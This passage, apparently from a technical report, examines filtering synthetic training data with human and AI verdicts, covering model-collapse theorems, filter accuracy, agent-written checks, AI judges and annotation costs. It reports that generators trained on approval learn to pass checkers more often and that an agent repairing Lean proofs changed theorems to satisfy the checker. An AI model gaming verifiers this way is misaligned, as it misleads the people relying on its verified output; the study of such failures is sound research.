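which is 3.4 for the cell images. For the 12B generator of math problems, which went from 63.9% to 81.0%, it is only 0.33. If training costs as much as 100,000 attempts, it pays for itself after about 29,000 cell images but only after about 300,000 math problems. As generators improve, there are fewer failures left to save.

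Stopping bad items early, as *Know When To Fold 'Em* does, further reduces the compute needed for filtering. In one example, an ordinary filter would have used 875 tokens on a solution that had computed 3 × 60 instead of 4 × 60. The saving varied widely, though, and in the worst case was only 11% of the tokens. If a rejected item took a third as much compute as a finished one, the gap between the two cell-image generators would fall from 34,300 attempts to the equivalent of 11,400. However, a short claim about a footbridge offers little opportunity to stop early.

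*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured this trade directly for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, by finding how many images from the original model match one image from the trained model on 398 new prompts. The reward came from an automatic object detector, so the study doesn't test learning from human verdicts, but people did check the results.

With a perfect picker, the answer was about 7.5. With a practical picker, a vision-language model that answers one yes-or-no question about each image, even the best of 16 was 9.3 percentage points behind according to two automatic judges, and 5.5 and 6.5 points behind in two checks by people. An automatic judge similar to the picker found no gap, because it accepted more of the picker's mistakes. A developer who filters with one LLM and evaluates with a similar one could be misled in the same way.

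The average also combines two kinds of prompts with very different results. About four fifths of the prompts didn't specify a position. For these, a person found a correct image among three from the original model as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. For prompts that did specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, eight images from the original model included a correct one only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original missed in 128 tries, though the original solved half of them with 1,024 tries.

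Training helps most with the kinds of item that the generator can produce but rarely does. Bhatnagar estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours of training saves compute overall, compared with generating 16 images per prompt, after about 134,000 prompts. This comparison understates the value of sampling for a dataset project, because a developer who filters can keep every good image among the 16.

### How good the filter has to be

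Training on unfiltered synthetic data can make a model worse, particularly over repeated rounds. Researchers call this model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob et al., 2024) uses the term for any model that performs worse than the generator of its training data, and examines how accurate a filter must be to prevent collapse.

A small model was first trained to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which a computer can check exactly. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the true values. The model's first choice was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time. The model could often generate a correct answer but could not reliably identify it, so filtering required information from outside the model.

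Their theorem gives a condition for the filter to succeed. Let *p* be the generator's error rate, φ the share of correct items that the filter keeps, and ψ its false acceptance rate. In the limit of unlimited data, the downstream model becomes perfectly accurate if

*p* < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the exact opposite of the true labels if *p* is above that threshold. The rule has a simple meaning. The filter keeps (1 − *p*)φ correct items and *p*ψ wrong ones for every item generated, and the inequality holds exactly when the correct ones are in the majority.

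| Filter | φ | ψ | Highest error rate it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Checkers after the generator trained on approval | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Checkers before that training | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The two middle values of ψ are the false acceptance rates of Wen and colleagues' readers, and the φ of 0.9 is an assumption. If a generator is wrong 60% of the time, 59% of the items accepted by the better checkers are correct, and the downstream model can learn the task. If training on approval raises ψ to 0.65 without changing the generator's error rate, only 48% of accepted items are correct, and the downstream model learns the wrong labels.

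The theorem treats ψ as fixed, which is reasonable for filtering because the generator keeps making the same mix of errors. Training against the checker changes the mix. In the earlier example with visible and hidden errors, training raised ψ from 0.50 to 0.87, so the threshold fell from 0.64 to 0.51. But the error rate also fell, from 40% to 26%, so the threshold stayed about 25 points above it.

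The theorem makes other strong assumptions:

- There are only two labels, and they are equally common.
- The filter judges each item independently.
- The downstream model is a simple linear classifier.
- The data are unlimited.

The first assumption roughly fits the fact-checking data, where every claim is either supported or refuted. The last assumption is the most misleading in practice. When data is limited, a model learns very little from a set that is 51% correct. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, a weak filter gave its best results with about 10,000 examples, and adding more made the model worse. An average error rate can also hide a category in which most claims are mislabeled.

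The experiments with real models agree with the general picture. On the eigenvalue task, training on 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on, produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. A filter with a threshold of about 0.65 was enough for the trained model to beat the generator, even though the generator was wrong about 80% of the time. Wrong eigenvalues can take many different values, so they probably interfere with learning less than wrong labels do when there are only two possible labels.

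A stronger model isn't always a better filter. On a news task, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write summaries and Llama 3 select the ones most predictable to it. Although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, training on its selections worked no better than training on random ones, while training on Llama 2's own selections worked better. A filter's value depends on φ and ψ for the output of the generator it filters, and a developer can estimate both from the expert-checked sample recommended earlier.

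### When filtering doesn't help

A filter that rejects too much can remove the most useful items. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic programs that had passed tests written by another model. Requiring two passed tests instead of one raised scores by about three points. Requiring more than two lowered them again, because the filter removed hard problems faster than easy ones. The hard problems were more useful for training, since in a separate comparison a training set weighted towards them beat one weighted towards easy problems by six points.

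Human checkers can also reject correct hard claims more often than correct easy ones. Suppose each checker independently accepts 95% of correct easy claims and 75% of correct hard ones. If three checkers must all accept an item, the dataset keeps 86% of the correct easy claims but only 42% of the correct hard ones.

Accepting programs that passed 60% to 80% of their tests worked better in most programming languages than requiring 100%. But a lower threshold needs thorough tests. Lowering the requirement to 70% reduced the score on a difficult benchmark by half a point with the simplest tests, but raised it by a point with more thorough ones.

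The filter rejected many correct programs. When junior programmers wrote their own tests for a sample, 49% of the programs that had failed the synthetic tests passed the new ones. The kappa between the synthetic tests and the experts' tests was only 0.07, which means the filter kept correct and incorrect programs at nearly the same rate. φ and ψ were therefore almost equal, and the filter's threshold was close to 0.50, the value with no filter.

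Correctness still mattered. Gureja and colleagues took about 41,000 problems, each with one passing and one failing solution, and trained one model on the passing solutions and another on the failing ones. The first did three points better. Because both models trained on the same problems, the comparison separates the value of correct answers from the harm of losing hard problems.

Even an accurate filter can make little difference. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu et al., 2024) tested this on Spider, a set of questions that a model answers by writing a database query. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the training answers for Llama 2 7B. Keeping only the answers that matched the known correct ones brought no significant improvement, whether the filtered set was the same size as the unfiltered one or smaller.

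Chan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The small model may learn something even from a stronger model's wrong answers, and the filter removed every answer to about 10% of the questions, which reduced variety. A third possible reason follows from the theorem. Filtering helps most when the generator is often wrong, but the large model was right on 77% of Spider's test questions, so its error rate was already far below the 0.50 at which unfiltered data would fail.

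A filter can use criteria other than approval. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) keeps synthetic examples whose effect on the downstream model resembles that of real data. In a large ad-ranking system, adding the whole synthetic pool made a standard measure of prediction error 0.211% worse than training on real data alone, while adding only the filtered pool made it 0.096% better.

A developer can also set the cutoff from data instead of guessing. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of judged items to guarantee a minimum quality on new ones. The guarantee requires the new items to resemble the judged ones. They will if the generator isn't retrained and its prompts stay similar, but each round of training requires a newly judged set.

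### Repeated rounds with an imperfect checker

Repeated fine-tuning on accepted items can greatly improve a model when the check is reliable. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, for five rounds on its own answers to school math problems, then tested it on new problems.

| Training data in each round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|
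| None (starting model) | 21.9% |
| All of its own answers | 15.3% |
| Its correct answers | 37.1% |
| Its correct answers, plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% |
| Its correct answers, plus outside answers to problems it failed | 44.6% |

The model got worse without a filter, as research on model collapse predicts, but with one it did as well as a model that was fine-tuned once on human-written solutions and scored 36.9%. The last two rows suggest that a filter should be combined with outside answers to problems the generator can't solve alone. Those answers came from another copy of the original model, which stood in for human labelers and could make extra attempts at the hard problems. On a smaller set of programming problems, however, the filtered methods all scored about the same.

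Amin and colleagues also prove that this process eventually solves nearly every training problem even if most of the outside answers are wrong, as long as some fixed share of them is right. The proof assumes that the model's own answers are checked perfectly and that the learner can fit its data exactly. For the fact-checking data, this result is another reason to have people write the false comparisons that the generator misses.

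Human checkers aren't perfect, and their consistent mistakes accumulate over many rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this in linear regression, where a model estimates unknown numbers from noisy data. The verifier has its own belief about those numbers and rejects any synthetic data point too far from what it would expect. The model then retrains on the accepted points. On average, after *k* rounds,

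(distance from the verifier's belief)² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × (starting distance)² + sampling noise

where ρ is a constant below 1. If each round uses more synthetic data, the noise disappears, and the model converges on whatever the verifier believes.

In a simple example, the true value is 10, the model's estimate starts at 7, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the distance between the two estimates. The model moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75, so its error falls from 3 to 1 to 0, then rises to 0.5 and 0.75. With more rounds, the error approaches 1, which is still lower than at the start. If the verifier's estimate were 14, the model would also improve at first, but its error would eventually approach 4, which is higher than at the start.

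A stricter verifier changes the speed of this process but not its end result, so a developer can't fix a biased standard by accepting fewer items. If checkers consistently count a bridge with two steel spans as a steel bridge, a stricter cutoff on their scores will teach the generator that interpretation sooner.

The early gains come from reducing random error. A model that starts with little real data makes noisy estimates, and even a somewhat biased verifier can rule out the worst of them. Yi and colleagues saw this in a generator of handwritten digits that began with only 500 real images. They kept the most realistic 10% of its output for each digit and retrained it 40 times. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, it reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got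 worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved for several rounds and then levelled off, even though its filter compared each summary with one written by a person.

The linear theory assumes there is one true model to recover. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for language. The theory fits factual labels better than style. It also describes a loop in which each generator trains on the previous one's output, so restarting each round from the original generator should limit this drift as well as the loss of variety.

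Developers who use other people's synthetic data have less control. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train partly on each other's output. Selecting more of one model's training data by human preference can eventually make that model satisfy its own users less, because the change also affects the other model, whose output the first model then trains on.

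### Choosing an approach

Almost any project should start with filtering, because RLHF with a reward model needs the same verdicts and reward model. The developer can filter a trial batch, measure the acceptance rate, φ and ψ, and use the formula for saved attempts to decide whether training is worthwhile. Filtering alone is better when most items already pass, the dataset is small, or the standard is likely to change. Best-of-n suits projects where every passage in a fixed list must yield an item.

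Fine-tuning on accepted items makes sense when few attempts pass and the developer needs many items, provided the accepted items cover every kind of case the dataset needs. It is simpler than RLHF and often gives most of the benefit, as it did for the math problems. Full RLHF is easier to justify when training by imitation brings little improvement. Sharma and colleagues' generator of reviewer questions barely improved when trained to imitate real questions, but it improved clearly with reinforcement learning, at least as scored by its own reward model. RLHF also needs the closest supervision, because ψ can rise during training and the value measured for the original generator no longer applies.

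Training and filtering can be used together, but their gains can't just be added together. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning typically raises a model's success rate on a single attempt but makes its outputs less varied, which lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. A filter then has less variety to choose from. In the math project, the larger, untrained generator gained more from the filter than the trained one and had the higher final acceptance rate, so it was the better choice for a developer who could use either.

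## What human judgments cost and what can replace them

Training and filtering both need verdicts, but these don't have to come from people. If a program or another LLM can judge items equally well for less money, the proposal fails the fifth premise because it costs more, even where it works. The price figures below come from ordinary preference training of chat assistants, and most of the evidence on substitutes comes from direct tests of checkers. Only the cell-image evidence, discussed again below, comes from a trained data generator.

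### The price of a judgment

*Human or Synthetic?* compares human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. It bases the human price on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples, or about $1.30 to $1.55 each, and uses the lower figure. Its synthetic pairs cost 1.02 cents each for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization. A small model wrote both responses and a larger one compared them 32 times, with the majority vote deciding which was preferred. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data, so fewer votes would have cut the cost further.

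The researchers trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on each data source. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as any human dataset, partly because $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness. Human data never caught up on summarization, and it became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where the best human dataset overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Small amounts of human data hurt Qwen 2.5 7B. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to recover.

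Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and one model's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. Models trained on human data improved more slowly, but those trained on the better human datasets were still improving at the largest budgets.

With a $13,000 budget and 95% to 99% of it spent on human data, mixing human and synthetic data nearly always did worse on average than using the better source alone. On summarization, Llama 3.1 8B won 52% to 56% of comparisons with mixed data, 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. This seems to contradict Ashok and May, who found that 125 human items improved a synthetic training set of 5,000, but the mixtures here contained far more human data. For helpfulness, the 95:5 split buys 9,500 human pairs and, because synthetic pairs are so cheap,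 about 64,000 synthetic ones. *Human or Synthetic?* leaves small amounts of targeted human data to future work.

The study provides little direct evidence about data generation, because its models were assistants that answer users. An LLM also scored them, and a model trained on one LLM's choices may have learned preferences that another LLM shares. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, the scoring LLM agreed with two human raters 72% and 76% of the time, slightly less often than the raters agreed with each other.

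Its prices are still useful for estimates. The pathologist in the cell-image project made 3,936 judgments, which at the helpfulness rates would cost about $5,100 from crowdworkers or $40 from an LLM. Crowdworkers can't do a pathologist's job, though. If each judgment took two minutes and a pathologist charged $150 an hour, the total would be about $19,700, and two pathologists working through three rounds of that size would cost about $118,000. The $40 option saves money only if the substitute can detect what the pathologist detects, and the automatic classifier in that project mostly couldn't.

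Whole items can be priced in the same way. Ashok and May estimated that about 16,900 synthetic items would match 200 human ones on the fact-checking set WANLI. At 1.02 cents each, the synthetic items would cost $172, so human items are worth buying only below 86 cents apiece. On the fairy-tale questions, the estimate was over 280,000 synthetic items, so human ones are worth buying at up to $14 each. A human item probably costs more than $1.30, because writing a claim takes longer than choosing between two replies. Even so, human items look worth buying for the fairy-tale questions, but not for WANLI.

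### What programs and proof checkers can certify

The available substitutes answer different questions.

| Substitute | What it can certify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The program passes its tests | Whether the tests match the task |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether anyone meant that statement |
| Comparison with a reference answer | The answer matches the key | Whether the key is right |
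| AI judge with a rubric | Nothing for certain, though it gives a likely verdict on any written criterion | Errors the judge makes consistently |

Programs are far better than people at answering questions that a program can settle. A script that subtracts 1931 from 1958 doesn't make mistakes from fatigue, and a developer can run it on every item. But programs can't determine whether a task was worth posing. A generator could write thousands of correct programs that add two numbers, and each would pass its tests.

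With proofs, the statement a computer checks can differ from the one a person had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One version is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false. The third swaps the order of "there exists" and "for all", so it means only that for each point, some point has a value at least as high. This is trivially true, because that second point can be the same as the first. Lean would accept a proof of this statement, and a dataset could then present it as a proof of the original theorem.

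This kind of error was common until recently. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. The paper's own agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them. Two LLM judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference was real translation errors. Letting the agent repair its drafts using Lean's error messages greatly increased the share of valid output, but the judges rejected nearly half of that increase because the repairs had changed the theorem to satisfy the checker.

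Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% of the statements for each, compared with 21% for its own single-attempt translations. Two newer models, which Zhang and colleagues had tested against human labels, reviewed the 54 rejections and found only 4 real translation errors, so the older judge was mostly rejecting correct translations. A developer who upgrades the generator but keeps the old judge will have the same problem.

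### When agents write the checks

A developer with thousands of different tasks can't write a separate test program for each and may want an AI agent to do it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works. An agent receives a task's instructions and software environment and writes a program that should pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. The researchers then run that program on hidden solutions whose validity they know. They use 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attempts to fool the program.

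All 19 models wrote checking programs that were too strict. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Results also depended on the software the agent ran in. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Astra when Opus ran in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, while OpenAI's Codex lowered the scores of all four GPT models tested in it.

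The filtering theorem in the previous section implies that Astra's checks, with φ at 0.674 and ψ at 0.054, could filter the output of a generator that is wrong up to 93% of the time. But the theorem assumes that the filter judges items independently, and the checks' mistakes come in clusters. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that rejected everything submitted for their task. A dataset filtered this way would lose whole tasks. A model would learn nothing from reinforcement learning on those tasks, because every attempt would get the same reward.

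In one banking task, the agent wrote a check to block unrelated changes to a customer's account. The check allowed only a list of permitted tools, which left out a harmless one for looking up past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that tool, so the check rejected them all. The agent had used up its test runs before confirming that any correct solution passed. Yin and colleagues closely examined 16 faulty checks. In eight, the agent had not confirmed that any correct solution passed, and in the other eight, it had tested only solutions that its mistaken rule happened to allow.

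A developer can catch the worst of these programs by running each on one solution known to be valid. In a separate batch of checks by Astra, about a third rejected every solution and caused over 90% of the false rejections. Discarding them would leave a fairly reliable set of checks, but for only two thirds of the tasks.

Published benchmarks have faulty checks too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because the original checks or answer keys were defective. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

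### AI judges, answer keys and rubrics

When a trusted answer exists, a checker only has to decide whether a new answer matches it. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well checkers do this on 2,000 answers that people had labelled, half of them correct. A program that compares mathematical expressions was right 67% of the time. It did well on numbers but hardly better than chance on free text. The best LLM was right 96% of the time.

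On 1,000 harder answers, on which five LLMs had split three to two, the program scored 76% and the best LLMs 88%. Rejecting every answer would have scored 71%, because that share was wrong, so the program and several of the LLMs added very little beyond that. Synthetic items are even harder to check in one respect, because they seldom come with a trusted answer, and the generator's own label is usually what needs checking.

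An AI judge can work without an answer key, and a rubric lets it apply much the same standard as a human checker. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives its LLM annotators nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, plus up to eight judged examples. An AI judge can assess criteria that no program can test, such as whether a passage supports a claim, but its verdict is only a prediction.

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) directly compared human and AI checks on a small set of synthetic questions. Their system, BenchMaker, uses GPT-4o mini to write multiple-choice questions for about half a cent each. They checked 80 random questions by hand and found six faulty ones. Three had the wrong answer marked as correct, and three had no correct option. Their AI judge flagged five questions, including three of the six faulty ones.

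| | People found a fault | People found no fault |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge flagged the item | 3 | 2 |
| AI judge passed the item | 3 | 72 |

The people and the judge agreed on 75 of the 80 questions, or 94%, but kappa is only 0.51. Deleting the questions the judge flagged would have lowered the share of faulty ones from 7.5% to 4%. With only six faulty questions, the judge's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The judge's two extra flags could also be real faults that the people missed.

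In the same project, Yuan and colleagues found that an AI judge gave harder problems lower ratings, even when the problems came from MATH, a respected human-written test whose problems they treated as sound. The judge wrote longer analyses of harder problems, and longer analyses tended to come with lower ratings. Once the researchers adjusted for the length of the analysis, the effect of difficulty was no longer significant. However, their correction applies to a generator's average score and doesn't fix the ratings of individual problems. A developer who filters with such a judge would therefore lose difficult problems, much as over-strict tests removed hard programming problems.

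These judges are old, and a current model would probably catch more of the six faults, but the comparison is still worth repeating with any new judge.

### Sending people only the doubtful items

A developer can also use routing, which means letting an AI judge handle easy items and paying people to judge the rest. Routing saves the most money when the items that look doubtful are the ones the AI gets wrong.

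Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report the most striking result. They claim to match full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels. Their method works on preference pairs from ordinary RLHF:

1. An LLM chooses the better response in every pair.
2. A reward model learns from those choices, then scores the same pairs.
3. For each pair, the developer subtracts the score of the response the LLM rejected from the score of the one it chose.
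4. Where the difference is large and positive, the LLM's choice stands. Where it is strongly negative, the developer reverses the choice without asking anyone. People judge the pairs just short of that point.
5. A new reward model trains on the human choices, each repeated four times, and on the LLM's safest choices. The cycle then repeats.

The method relies on the reward model learning the LLM's usual pattern. Suppose an LLM nearly always rejects footbridge claims with invented deaths but accepts one by mistake. The reward model will give that claim a low score, and the mismatch shows that something is wrong. But if the LLM never does the subtraction for claims about the bridge's age, accepting wrong ones is its usual pattern. The reward model will learn to score them highly, so no mismatch will flag them for a person to check.

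Xu and colleagues tested the method on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset of 161,000 pairs and a summarization dataset of 93,000. The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on helpfulness and harmlessness with 6% of the human labels, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summarization with 7%. They then used each reward model to relabel its whole dataset and trained an assistant on the new labels. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each assistant to one without preference training.

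| Source of the labels | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| LLM only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| LLM, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| LLM, plus people on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The claim is weaker than it looks because the "human" labels had been altered. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in the first dataset and 20% in the second, and every experiment treated the altered labels as the truth. The method matched this standard with 6% of the labels, but creating the standard required all of them.

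The altered labels also make the method's task easier. When the method sent a doubtful pair for human judgment, it got back the cleaned label. Real annotators would have given the original label, and they probably make most of their mistakes on these pairs. Labels that one reward model has already cleaned should also be easier for another to learn.

Xu and colleagues defend altering the labels by arguing that the originals contained many errors. An assistant trained on the altered labels won more often than one trained on the originals (55.7% versus 51.0% on the first dataset). That is a good reason to clean the data, but it doesn't show that the method would work as well with real annotators.

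The comparison with random pairs is stronger evidence than the comparison with full annotation. Both selection methods used the same number of labels from the same altered source, and choosing doubtful pairs gave clearly better results than choosing random ones on the first dataset and somewhat better results on the second. The lead over full annotation is only about two points on tests of 4,000 examples, which is close to what chance could produce.

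The percentages don't transfer to smaller projects either. Six percent of 161,000 is about 9,700 labels, or $12,600 at $1.30 each. For the 2,000 footbridge-style items in the training loop, 6% would be 120 verdicts, and nothing in these experiments suggests that 120 would be enough.

More cautious forms of routing keep people involved throughout. *CropReward* (2026), a project on cropping photographs, has five AI models vote on each pair of crops and uses their agreement to decide how many people should judge it. People supply every final label without seeing the AI votes, so the votes can't sway them. By contrast, the router in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) sends questions to an AI by default, because the AI beats non-expert raters on most of them, and uses people only for a narrow set where they do clearly better.

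A router that selects items by the AI's uncertainty cannot find the errors the AI makes with high confidence. *JABER* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which people and the AI share a lasting bias and the system must choose the next check on an existing label. For most projects, a simpler precaution is to also send people a random sample of the high-confidence items. Xu and colleagues do this once, at the start, with fewer than 0.1% of the pairs.

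### Where people are still the best judges

Some criteria are about people's reactions, such as whether a sentence reads clearly, whether a math problem suits a classroom, or whether counsellors find a simulated client believable. An AI judge can assess these only by predicting what people would say. Lambert notes that academic studies find synthetic preference data about as good as human data, yet leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

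*EuroExec* (2026) tested models on open-ended executive decisions and concluded that human experts are the best way to assess the answers. The one AI judge it tried showed the biases that earlier research had described. But a different panel of experts would have produced different results, and the same experts may not be available to assess the next model.

People also have to say what a task is for. Only the developer, or someone else who knows the intended use, can decide whether a correct item is worth including. People can notice faults that no rubric covers.

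The case for human verdicts is much weaker when the only question is whether an answer is correct. A script can do the footbridge subtraction, and a current LLM may well judge whether a short passage supports a claim better than a tired person with two minutes. In *TheoPhysEval*, specialists had to correct their own solutions to expert calculations after seeing the model's. Human verdicts on correctness remain the best signal mainly in specialised fields where the AI misses what a trained person sees, as the classifier did with the cell images.

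### How many verdicts a substitute needs

Human verdicts are still needed to find out how good a substitute is, and the number depends on what the developer wants to know.

A modest sample of human ratings is enough to estimate what share of a dataset people would accept. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, combines AI ratings of every item with human ratings of a random sample. In the simplest version, the developer adjusts the AI's average rating by the average gap between human and AI ratings on the sample. Suppose the AI accepts 90% of 2,000 items. On a sample of 100, it accepts 88 and people accept 80. The estimate is then 90% minus 8 percentage points, or 82%.

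Let *n*\* be the number of human verdicts that would give the desired precision without any AI, *N* the number of AI verdicts, and *R*² the share of the variation in human verdicts that the AI's verdicts predict. Kim's formula, rearranged, gives the number of human verdicts needed:

*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)

With *R*² at 0.7, 65 human verdicts and 2,000 AI verdicts together give as precise an estimate as 200 human verdicts alone. Adding more AI verdicts helps very little, since *n* can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which here is 60. A weaker judge replaces fewer human verdicts. The BenchMaker table implies an *R*² of about 0.26, which would lower the number needed only from 200 to about 150.

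The developer can reduce the number of human verdicts a little further by having people judge more of the items on which the AI predicts their verdicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the AI's predictions have an *R*² of 0.8 on half of 1,000 items and 0.3 on the other half. The best division is 33 human verdicts on the first half and 61 on the second. That totals 94, compared with about 101 if the developer samples both halves equally. The developer first needs a pilot study to obtain the *R*² values.

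A fairly small sample is also enough to decide whether an AI can take an annotator's place. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the AI with each human annotator, with an allowance for its lower cost, and approves the replacement if the AI does better than at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether the members of a panel that includes the AI agree with each other about as well as the members of an all-human panel, and reports that around 100 annotated items are often enough. This test can't detect errors that the AI and the people share, and a pass means little if the people hardly agree among themselves.

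Human-labeled examples can also improve an automatic substitute for human judgment. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a study of search results, found that sixteen human labels per topic clearly raised the agreement between automatic graders and people. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels probably helped because written guidelines don't show exactly where people draw the line between grades. Adding a few borderline footbridge claims, such as the one about the steel bridge, to an AI judge's rubric could make that line clearer.

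Measuring the false acceptance rate, ψ, takes many more verdicts, because the developer needs a good number of wrong items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that correcting a judge's bias requires a set of human-labelled items. If a judge accepts a share *a* of a dataset, the true share of good items is

(*a* − ψ) / (φ − ψ)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the items and φ is 0.95. Then 89% of the items are good if ψ is 0.5, but only 67% are good if ψ is 0.8.

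At BenchMaker's fault rate of 7.5%, a random sample of 100 items would contain seven or eight faulty ones. Finding 50 faulty items takes about 670 verdicts, and even with that many, an estimated ψ of 50% could be off by 14 points either way. The developer could instead plant 50 errors, for example by reversing correct labels, but this measures how well the judge catches planted errors, which may be easier to spot than the generator's own.

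The developer has to measure ψ again after each round of training. At $1.30 a verdict, 670 crowdworker verdicts cost about $870 per round. The same number of verdicts from the pathologist in the earlier example would cost about $3,350.
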